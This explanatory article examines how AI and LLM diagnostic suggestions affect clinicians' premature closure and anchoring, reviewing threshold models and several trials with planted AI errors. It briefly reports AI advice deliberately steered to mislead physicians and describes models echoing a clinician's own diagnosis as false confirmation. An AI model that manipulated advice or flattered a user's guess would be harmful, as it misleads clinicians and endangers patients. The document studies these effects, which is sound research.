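# Premature Closure in Clinical Reasoning When AI Recommendations Are Present

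## Premature closure and how an AI suggestion could cause it

Premature closure is an error in clinical reasoning in which a clinician settles on a diagnosis or plan before considering the reasonable alternatives. For example, a doctor might decide that a cough is bronchitis and so never ask about weight loss, which would point to a tumour. This is premature closure even if the patient does have bronchitis, because the term describes how the doctor stopped reasoning.

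Researchers have studied the error since at least the 1980s. It has drawn new attention because software can now put a diagnosis in front of a clinician while she is still thinking. Some of this software estimates a single risk, such as the risk of sepsis. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language, can produce a whole ranked list of diagnoses from a typed description of the patient. Such a list might remind a doctor of a disease she had forgotten, or it might make her stop looking. (Whether the models themselves settle too early is a separate matter from what their output does to the person reading it.)

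In an early study of the error, *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave three case abstracts to physicians, residents and medical students and asked them to write complete, precise problem lists. Premature closure occurred often, raters agreed well on where it occurred, and it seemed about as common among the physicians as among the students. In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) used a computer-based algorithm to audit real case records. In 24 of 35 records, the diagnostic conclusion seemed unjustified in a way characteristic of premature closure. Other physicians had accepted these conclusions without question, and the conclusions distorted later decisions about tests and treatment. A diagnosis already in the record is an outside suggestion to the next doctor, so the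 finding is somewhat relevant to suggestions from software.

Twenty years later, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) made premature closure prominent. The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety errors involved injury, and 33 patients died. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, about six per case, some in the organisation of care and some in the clinician's thinking. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

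The physician Pat Croskerry tied premature closure to a wider theory of cognitive bias. Experienced diagnosticians rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, to recognise patterns quickly, but these sometimes lead them wrong. AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes two of the most common biases in its summary of a series Croskerry led. Premature closure is diagnosing on preliminary or incomplete information. Anchoring is failing to reconsider a provisional diagnosis when conflicting information arrives or, more broadly, staying too close to the first answer seen or given.

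In practice the two often occur together. AHRQ PSNet describes a patient who left hospital with a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis of the central nervous system, an inflammation of its blood vessels. Over the following outpatient visits, clinicians came to think of the diagnosis as established, and the chart no longer called it provisional. Nobody revisited the diagnosis when contradictory results came in, and the patient spent a long time on the wrong treatment.

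### How clinicians build and prune a differential diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked. Clinicians start one early, often within minutes of hearing the complaint, and the first candidates guide the questions they ask and the signs they look for. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues describe two processes in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*. One retrieves possible diagnoses rapidly and largely automatically, drawing mostly on experience, while the other is slower and conscious, and applies formal knowledge to reach a conclusion. Each new answer, examination finding or test result makes some candidates likelier and others less so, and the clinician drops those that no longer deserve attention.

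Doctors therefore normally drop some candidate diagnoses as they work, since they could never reach a conclusion otherwise. Ferreira, Menezes and colleagues write in *Medicine Beyond Machines* that physicians must avoid both reasoning too broadly, which leads to irrelevant hypotheses and needless tests, and narrowing too quickly, which risks dismissing a critical diagnosis.

The differential is part of the option set, which is the diagnoses, tests and treatments that a clinician has actively considered for a patient. The set includes treatments because, in shared decision-making, the clinician and patient compare the reasonable options and choose based on the patient's values. A patient cannot choose a treatment that nobody mentions, and this matters most in preference-sensitive decisions, where the best of several medically reasonable options depends on the patient's values.

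### When stopping is reasonable

A hypothetical 52-year-old man has had burning pain behind his breastbone for two days. It is worse after meals, and he gets a little short of breath on the stairs. An electrocardiogram and blood tests have made a heart attack unlikely. His doctor estimates the probability of acid reflux at 80%, a strained chest muscle at 12%, a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) at 5%, and all other causes combined at 3%. Is it reasonable for her to settle on reflux and stop considering other causes?

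The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that missing a clot costs 100 units of harm, that testing a patient who has no clot costs 1 unit, and that the test is always right. Let *p* be the probability of a clot. If the doctor does not test, her expected loss is 100 × *p*. If she does test, it is 1 × (1 − *p*), because the test is wasted only on patients without a clot. The two losses are equal when

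*p* = 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%.

If the probability of a clot is above that figure, she should keep it on the list until she has tested for it; otherwise she does better to drop it. At 5%, testing is clearly better. Among a hundred men like this one, stopping at reflux would miss five clots, a loss of 500 units, whereas testing all of them would waste 95 units.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the expected value of treating as *p*·U₁ + (1 − *p*)·U₂ and of not treating as *p*·U₃ + (1 − *p*)·U₄. U₁ and U₃ are the values of the outcomes with and without treatment for a patient who has the disease, and U₂ and U₄ are the same values for a patient without it. The benefit of treating is U₁ − U₃, and the harm of treating needlessly is U₄ − U₂. Setting the two expected values equal gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). The greater the benefit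 relative to the harm, the lower the probability of disease at which the doctor should treat.

Tests miss some cases and raise false alarms, so *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease that account for a test's reliability and risks. If the probability is below the lower one, called the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper one, she should treat without further testing. She should test only if the probability is between the two.

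For clots in the lung, *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (Kline et al., 2004) used this method and estimated the testing threshold at 1.8%, close to the invented 1%. A missed clot can kill, but looking for one also has risks. *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism* lists radiation, reactions to the contrast dye, possible kidney damage, and the discovery of small clots that may not matter. About 70% of the patients doctors send for a scan have no clot.

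Kline and colleagues also used data on 3,148 emergency patients at ten US hospitals to build a checklist for deciding when a doctor can stop looking for a clot. The patient must be under 50, with a pulse below 100 and blood oxygen above 94%. The patient must also have no swelling in one leg, not be coughing up blood or taking oestrogen, and have had no previous clot and no recent surgery or injury. According to the trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, 1.4% of patients who met all eight conditions, and whom doctors already considered low-risk, had clots. That is below the threshold, but the confidence interval of 0.5% to 3% extends above it. In a later trial summarised by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), using the checklist significantly reduced the need for CT scans in low-risk adults.

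A doctor who uses the checklist to rule out a clot can explain why she shortened her list of possible diagnoses, so the pruning is justified. The 52-year-old man fails the first condition, so she cannot use the checklist to rule out a clot in him.

### Routes from a suggestion to a shorter list

Suppose an AI system reads the man's notes and lists reflux first. Reflux is the most likely cause, but the man could be harmed if the doctor stops looking there while the probability of a clot is still 5%. Narrowing is a reduction in the options a doctor considers that results from seeing an AI suggestion, whether or not the final decision is wrong. A suggestion could cause narrowing in several ways.

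Anchoring is the most familiar mechanism. The doctor reads "reflux" and then interprets other findings to fit it, attributing the breathlessness to poor fitness and the slightly fast pulse to nerves. Experiments from before the present AI systems make this plausible. In a thesis, LeBlanc (2000) steered participants towards a correct or an alternative diagnosis, then asked them to identify clinical signs in photographs of patients or in electrocardiogram strips. The suggested diagnosis affected how likely participants were to report relevant signs and how they interpreted ambiguous ones. LeBlanc also varied how credible the suggestion was, added a second suggested diagnosis, and reduced the number of alternatives. These changes had a large effect on the participants' conclusions and a fairly small one on the signs they reported. If software suggestions work in the same way, the number of diagnoses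 displayed could matter a good deal, though that is an extrapolation.

A doctor can also stop searching simply because she has found a plausible answer, without distorting any evidence. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search when someone reading an image finds one abnormality and overlooks a second. The doctor in the example never asks whether the man has been on a long flight or had a swollen calf, because reflux already accounts for the pain. An AI suggestion supplies the plausible answer sooner, perhaps before she has taken the full history.

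Software can also lead to premature closure through what it leaves out. Automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, includes both following wrong advice and missing what the machine did not flag. Suppose the hospital's system raises alerts for heart attacks and for tears in the aorta, but raises none for this man. The system has given no wrong advice, but the doctor may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing dangerous is going on, even though the system is not designed to detect clots.

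Sometimes the doctor already has a diagnosis in mind. She types "probably reflux" into a chat window along with the history, and the model replies that reflux is the most likely explanation. This agreement looks like a second opinion but may be echoing, which is a model's repetition of the clinician's own diagnoses or plans as if it had reached them independently. If her diagnosis is wrong and the agreement makes her surer of it, the result is false confirmation. She may then skip a test she would otherwise have ordered. The systematic review *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* includes a study of physicians in which higher confidence was associated with fewer requests for additional diagnostic tests. That is a correlation from a study without AI advice, and confident doctors may often have good reason to be confident, so the study supports only the step from higher confidence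 to fewer tests.

Finally, the tool's design could contribute to premature closure. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* that "decision support" is a misnomer for most medical AI. Developers train models to reproduce experts' decisions because these are easy to score against, and the resulting tool gives users a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgement. Sokol and colleagues argue that this limits independent reasoning and discourages exploration. Their main example is sepsis in children, where the definition is uncertain and what matters is whether the child is getting better or worse. A model that uses measurements from a single moment may give the same prediction for a recovering child and a deteriorating one if their measurements happen to match. A doctor who receives only the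 prediction has little to reason with. Sokol and colleagues argue for tools that support the steps of reasoning, but they do not report an experiment showing that finished conclusions lead clinicians to consider fewer diagnoses.

An AI suggestion can also widen the set of diagnoses a doctor considers. Ferreira and colleagues fear that passive use of LLMs will narrow physicians' judgement, but they also give an example of the opposite. A doctor facing vague abdominal pain leans towards gastritis, and a model suggests mesenteric ischaemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply to the gut. She goes back to the case and orders the test that finds it. Experiments are needed to show which effect prevails, and under what conditions.

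Each route predicts a different pattern that researchers can look for. If doctors are anchoring, they should hold on to the AI's answer when contrary findings arrive. If they are ending the search early, they should ask fewer questions and request fewer results. Errors of omission should cluster around diseases the tool does not cover. False confirmation can occur only if the doctor had formed an opinion before seeing the output.

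### Telling narrowing apart from other effects

Researchers usually study these effects with vignettes, which are written patient cases. Many experiments also use planted errors, which researchers put into the AI advice to see whether clinicians catch them. Planted errors are a good test of whether clinicians follow wrong advice, but they can miss narrowing altogether, because even a correct suggestion can lead clinicians to consider fewer diagnoses.

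The chest-pain case shows how the outcomes can occur separately. If the man has a clot, the AI suggests reflux, and the doctor records reflux, she has followed wrong advice. If she first favoured a strained muscle and switched to reflux after reading the output, she has changed her mind, and whether that was an improvement depends on what the man actually has. Now suppose the man has reflux and she favoured it all along, but after seeing the AI's answer she stops considering a clot, the most dangerous possibility. Her diagnosis is unchanged and correct, so a study that scored only final diagnoses would record a success and not detect that she had stopped considering a clot.

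Four measures help to tell these cases apart, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it could show in the chest-pain case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the list | Doctors who see the AI's answer write down two diagnoses, and those who do not write down four | The missing entries may have been far-fetched |
| Whether the correct or the dangerous diagnosis is on the list | The clot appears on fewer lists after the suggestion | A doctor may list the clot and still do nothing about it |
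| Changes of answer | Doctors move from muscle strain to reflux | A doctor who keeps her answer may still have dropped the alternatives |
| Further tests sought | Fewer doctors order a test for a clot | Justified pruning also reduces testing |

A combination of measures works better. It is worrying when a doctor drops a diagnosis from the list after seeing the AI's suggestion and doesn't order the test that would have confirmed or ruled it out, even though the diagnosis was above its testing threshold and the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient.

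AI output can itself be the new information that justifies dropping a diagnosis. If a well-validated tool estimated the man's risk of a clot at 0.3%, that estimate would justify pruning the clot. A list that puts reflux first and omits a clot contains no such estimate. It ranks the most likely explanations, and the threshold calculation shows why likelihood alone is a poor guide to what a doctor can safely ignore.

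### The hindsight objection

Some researchers doubt that premature closure is a distinct error. Dhaliwal (2016), in *Premature closure?*, argues that clinicians apply the label based on the outcome. A physician who makes a difficult diagnosis from little information is called brilliant if she is right but accused of premature closure if she is wrong, even though her thinking may have been the same. In a published response, one reader used the term "the hypothesis of special cause" for the belief Dhaliwal disputes, that bad outcomes must come from a different and more error-prone kind of thinking than good ones.

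*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) provides direct evidence for the complaint. In the study, 37 physicians read eight case workups and ticked off the cognitive biases they saw in each. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half of the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied the diagnosis was correct and 3.45 when it implied the diagnosis was wrong. They also agreed little, if at all, more than chance on which biases were present. Agreement scores for individual biases ran from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

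This considerably weakens the 2005 finding of Graber and colleagues. Their reviewers knew that all 100 cases had gone wrong, and there was no comparison group of correct diagnoses, in which premature closure might have been just as common. It weakens the studies from the 1980s less. Voytovich and colleagues reported good agreement between raters, probably because the task was different. Their raters judged written conclusions about a short case abstract, which can be checked against the facts given. Zwaan's physicians had to infer a state of mind from a workup, choosing from a list of biases.

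Dhaliwal also argues that a doctor who has never heard of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, cannot diagnose it by thinking more carefully. Norman and colleagues likewise put knowledge at the centre of diagnostic expertise. The 52-year-old man's doctor may reason without fault and still leave out the clot because she does not know that a clot can feel like this. Graber and colleagues, however, found inadequate knowledge to be uncommon, and Sokol and colleagues also hold that most diagnostic errors have other causes. Reviews of past errors cannot easily settle the dispute, because a chart seldom shows whether a doctor did not know of a possibility or knew of it and stopped before considering it.

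Experiments can avoid much of this problem. Researchers can randomly assign clinicians to two groups, give both the same vignette, show the AI suggestion to only one group, and ask everyone to list every diagnosis they are considering. Random assignment spreads knowledge about evenly between the groups, so not knowing how clots present would shorten both groups' lists about equally. Researchers don't need to know the patient's final diagnosis or judge whether a clinician was biased. If the AI group's lists are shorter, or fewer of them include the clot, the suggestion caused the difference. If the suggestion instead fills gaps in the doctors' knowledge, as in the mesenteric ischaemia example, the AI group's lists will be longer.

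Someone must still judge which diagnoses were reasonable enough to belong on the list. A panel can do this before the experiment begins, so that participants' answers can't influence its decisions. Its members may still disagree, but it is much easier to settle which diseases can cause burning chest pain in a 52-year-old man than what a colleague was thinking.

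## Experiments in which the AI advice is wrong

Suppose researchers write a vignette about the 52-year-old man with chest pain in which he does have a clot in the lung. They ask an LLM for its diagnoses, and it lists the clot near the top. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, read the original list. For the other half, the researchers replace the clot with esophageal spasm and change the model's reasoning to match. If clearly fewer doctors in the second group diagnose the clot, the planted error is the likely cause.

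Researchers plant errors because real ones may be too rare to study in a small experiment. If a tool were wrong in 2% of cases, 22 doctors who each diagnosed six patients would see about three errors in total. Planting errors in three of the six vignettes raises that number to 66. The researchers also know which advice is wrong, and no real patient is at risk.

In this example both groups have AI, so the comparison shows only how much worse doctors do with flawed advice than with sound advice. Some doctors who miss the clot after reading the altered list would have missed it without AI too. The list did not cause their error, but they lacked the help that the other group received. To distinguish this missing help from harm caused by the flawed advice, researchers also need to know how doctors do without AI.

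### Errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), a preprint later published in NEJM AI, reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. The 22 physicians in the control group were offered the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

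Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. Their rubric covered the accuracy of the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the quality of the proposed next steps. The control group averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The participating physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

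The two average scores differ by 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report a difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because they used a statistical model to adjust for other influences on the scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can leave these influences uneven despite random assignment. In an invented example, experienced physicians score 10 points higher than the rest, and 13 of the 22 physicians with flawed advice are experienced but only 8 of the 22 with sound advice. The imbalance would raise the flawed-advice average by about 2.3 points relative to the other group, so the raw gap would understate the harm by that amount. Adjusting for experience would correct this. Adjustment also widened the gap for the top diagnosis, from 14.4 points to 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6).

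These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the physicians did as well as the control group on the three sound vignettes, they would have scored about 28 points lower than the control group on the other three. The loss was probably larger still among physicians who opened the recommendations, since the errors could not have affected those who never did. However, the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover, and the sample is small enough that six people could noticeably change an average.

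Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the group given some wrong advice to automation bias. But correct advice may well have raised the control group's scores, so part of the difference may reflect help that the other group didn't get. Because every physician in the trial was offered AI advice, the trial cannot show whether a physician whose AI is wrong half the time does worse than one who has no AI. It does show that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate it.

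A warning at the moment of decision might help where training is not enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They again used six vignettes with errors in three, this time with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a later model. Both groups were exposed to the errors, but only one received a nudge, which had two parts. First, the researchers told these physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, so that they knew roughly what to expect. Then, for each case, they showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, derived from the average of three LLMs from different model families.

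The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, and because they received both parts of the nudge together, it is impossible to tell from the trial which part helped. Errors may also have been easier to detect with the traffic light than they would be in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors, and other capable models could probably spot a mistake that ChatGPT-5.1 had not made. When a model errs unprompted, the cause may be a gap in its training data, and other models with the same gap may rate the mistake highly. The physician would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and could take it as confirmation.

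### Outcomes that contradict the AI

A vignette usually ends with the diagnosis, so the physician never learns how the patient fared, though in practice doctors sometimes do. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians recruited online, that tested whether a run of patient outcomes at odds with the tool would correct physicians' view of it.

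Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician read the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, patients had a 70% chance of recovering with the drug and a 20% chance without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others.

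Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the less sensitive ones.

The physicians' treatment choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. At these treatment rates, a typical physician would see about 19 of the 30 highly sensitive patients recover but only about 14 of the others, because she had treated fewer of them. The label looks right unless she counts treated and untreated patients separately. She would also have left only about three of the highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to show much about how they do without the drug. That may be why the average rating for those patients was so close to 70, the percentage who recovered when they got the drug.

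This explanation works less well for the second experiment, in which 118 other physicians used a drug that did nothing. Highly sensitive and less sensitive patients both had a 70% chance of recovering, with or without the drug. A typical physician left about 19 of the 30 less sensitive patients untreated and could see most of them recover anyway. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the less sensitive ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero for both. Those who gave the drug to more of the less sensitive patients tended to rate it higher for them (a correlation of 0.57). One would expect this if people remember the patients who took a drug and recovered, and forget those who recovered without it.

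Not all of that error is due to the AI, because people often credit a useless remedy when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues had no group of physicians who worked without labels, but the labels do account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, since the patients differed in nothing else. In the first experiment, how physicians treated patients did not differ significantly with their general attitudes to AI or with how reliable they thought this AI had been.

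Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is weaker for the sixtieth patient than for the first few, and it hardly justifies the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all the results. Vinas and colleagues also warn that the task was artificial. A real clinician would have the patient's history, other illnesses and more than two possible actions to consider, and any of these might prompt her to question a label.

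The physicians followed a wrong label and did not change their minds when the outcomes contradicted it. That resembles premature closure on a treatment plan. However, they could only choose whether to treat, so the experiments cannot show whether the labels made them consider fewer options.

### How often clinicians give way

Physicians may follow wrong AI advice more often when it is designed to mislead them. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* (Hudes) describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, on neurocritical care, the intensive care of life-threatening brain and nerve conditions. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases with AI advice, some of it steered towards a harmful choice. The physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation.

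The physicians avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, although almost none realised that anyone had tampered with the advice. Rejecting a bad recommendation seems easier than recognising that its source is compromised, and a doctor who overrules the AI on one patient may still trust it for the next. The 49.4% figure applies only to decisions that the researchers had selected for bad advice, so it does not estimate how often physicians would cause harm in ordinary use. It also needs peer review before anyone relies on it heavily.

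*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. They did better overall with the AI, but experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after inaccurate AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in several medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

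The two figures differ so much partly because they count different things. The pathology rate includes only experts who were right unaided and then switched to a wrong answer, whereas the neurocritical-care figure includes every harmful choice on a targeted decision, whatever the physician would have done alone. The pathology rate therefore isolates active harm better, but some of the reversals might have happened without any AI, because people who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, do not always give the same answer.

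Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, here meaning how far the AI's number pulled the expert's final estimate towards it. Researchers often express this as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model also based on averaging, and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did.

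Giving advice the same weight as one's own estimate is generally rational when the adviser is competent and has judged independently, though people typically move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. It becomes a problem when clinicians give bad advice the same weight. Time pressure seems to make this worse. In each round the experts judged half of the images under a time limit, and on those images they relied more on the AI. They did not overturn correct answers more often, but the wrong answers they moved to were further from the truth. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

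### Explanations as a safeguard

Before LLMs became common in medicine, one popular proposal was that an AI should show its reasons so that clinicians could see when it was wrong. Regulatory guidance recommended this, although nobody had established that it worked. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

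The clinicians read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For every patient they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. The first two vignettes had no AI predictions, and the next six came with predictions from either a standard model (three vignettes) or a model that the researchers had made systematically biased (three vignettes). The last came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the AI's prediction was based on.

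| Condition | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing. Yet the researchers had tried to make the faults obvious. Bone density is irrelevant to these diagnoses, but some explanations showed the biased model responding to low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was faulty and stop relying on it. The clinicians in the survey were young (half were 34 or under) and were chosen because they make treatment decisions,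 so others might understand such explanations better. The explanations were also highlighted X-rays, and an LLM's written reasons could work better or worse.

Because the clinicians also worked without AI, this experiment can distinguish harm caused by biased advice from the loss of helpful advice. The clinicians did worse with biased advice than they had alone. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, even though the unaided vignettes always came first, because accuracy rose with the standard AI in the same later part of the survey.

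The Hospitalist reports that when clinicians received biased AI advice without explanations, their accuracy fell mainly because specificity fell, meaning that they more often accepted a diagnosis the patient did not have. They judged pneumonia, heart failure and COPD separately, so accepting one did not force them to reject another. The wrong advice therefore seems mostly to have added false diagnoses to their conclusions, which is an error but nearly the opposite of the narrowing seen in premature closure.

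### From wrong advice to a shorter list

These experiments show that clinicians adopt wrong advice, including those with training and years of practice. It is much less clear whether the advice also makes them consider fewer diagnoses, because an experiment can show this only if the researchers score the full list of diagnoses.

The 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues comes closest to measuring premature closure. Its rubric covered the whole differential, but the graders combined the differential with the evidence and the next steps into a single percentage. The score could have fallen because physicians dropped good alternatives, or because they argued badly for the ones they kept. Even a separate score for the differential would leave some doubt, because a list can become less accurate without getting shorter. For example, a doctor who reads the altered list for the chest-pain case might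 write down a spasm where she would have written a clot. The nudge trial also scored reasoning against an expert rubric, and its overall difference of 7.6 points is ambiguous in the same way.

None of the measures in these experiments would show that a clinician had stopped considering a diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a list of diagnoses and had them judge every one, so nobody could forget to consider heart failure. The pathology experts gave a percentage, the physicians in the Vinas experiments chose whether to treat, and the main result in the neurocritical-care preprint is the rate of harmful choices.

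Comparing two groups that both receive AI advice can also miss a drop in the number of diagnoses doctors list. If doctors listed four diagnoses on their own but only two after reading any AI output, sound or flawed, the two groups' lists would be equally long even though the AI had halved them. A third group without AI would reveal the effect.

Planted errors also differ from real ones in how often they occur. In the 2025 trial, the physicians given flawed advice saw errors in half of their vignettes. In Jabbour's survey, the AI was wrong in half of the vignettes that included it, and in the Vinas experiments the labels were worthless throughout. Real tools should err less often, though perhaps not always by much. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes a test on 100 clinical cases in which the worst-performing models made at least one severely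 harmful recommendation in about one of every 4.5 cases. That figure counts any severe error among many recommended actions, so it is not a rate of wrong diagnoses.

The average loss in a trial therefore cannot be applied to a clinic. If the loss on flawed vignettes in the 2025 trial was about 28 points, a tool that erred in 5% of cases would lower the average score across all cases by about 1.4 points, not counting any gain from its sound advice. This assumes that clinicians would accept a rare error about as often as a common one, which is doubtful. A physician who catches one planted error may read the remaining advice more warily, but if the tool errs only once in fifty cases, she might stop checking long before the first error.

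The steered advice, false labels and biased predictions all showed clinicians something wrong that they could in principle check. Real models also leave out things they should recommend, and an omission gives the clinician nothing to check. In the Stanford test, models' scores for recommending all the highly appropriate actions ranged from 28.2% to 67.1%.

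## Experiments on who answers first, the clinician or the AI

Committing first means that the clinician records her own answer before she sees the AI's. The argument for it is that she can notice an omission in the AI's list only if she has something to compare it with. Suppose the doctor of the 52-year-old man with chest pain writes down reflux, muscle strain and a clot, and the AI then lists reflux, muscle strain and gallstones. She can see that the clot is missing, but she might never have thought of it if she had read the AI's list first.

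A clinician who reads the AI's answer first risks premature closure on it. Recording her own diagnosis first also risks premature closure, because she may then defend what she wrote. For example, a doctor who has already recorded gastritis may dismiss a model's suggestion of mesenteric ischaemia. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues note in *Who Goes First?* (2022) that psychologists have found that people struggle to reverse a decision, partly because they have put effort into it and partly because they look for evidence that supports it.

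### Both orders compared in 70 physicians

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with written instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Both groups could also see a synthesis generated by the model, which covered its agreements and disagreements with the physician and included criticisms of each diagnosis.

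Physicians scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. They gave points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Answers scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| AI-second group, after seeing it | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

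The trial had no separate group without AI, so the paper's 75% for physicians with conventional resources only comes from the AI-second group's first answers. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's analysis, and some of it could come from a second look at the case. These physicians also knew the AI's analysis was coming, so they may have tried less hard the first time. That probably did not lower the baseline much, because physicians in an earlier trial with the same vignettes had a median score of 74% with conventional resources.

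The paper also reports the AI's score when working alone inconsistently, as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 90% may be the rounded median and the 87% the mean. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers, five for each vignette, and did not differ significantly from the score of physicians who used the AI.

The overall difference between the two orders was 3.0 points in favour of AI first (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

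On the final diagnosis and next steps, which account for 4 of the 19 points, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16). The researchers compared the groups on this secondary outcome with a simple t-test on cases. That test treats several answers from one physician as if they came from different people, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. Even if the advantage is real, it does not show that the AI-first physicians reasoned better, because the model was usually right on these vignettes and a physician who simply adopted its answer would have gained points.

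The AI's advice made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (about 8%), by one point in 11 cases and by two in the other. No errors had been planted in the analysis, so these drops followed the model's ordinary output. The AI-first group has no comparable figure because its physicians gave no answer before seeing the analysis. If the analysis led one of them to drop a diagnosis she would have reached alone, her score would look the same as that of a physician who would never have thought of it. The 8% is therefore not evidence that seeing the AI's analysis second is riskier than seeing it first.

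### When the AI has read the clinician's answer

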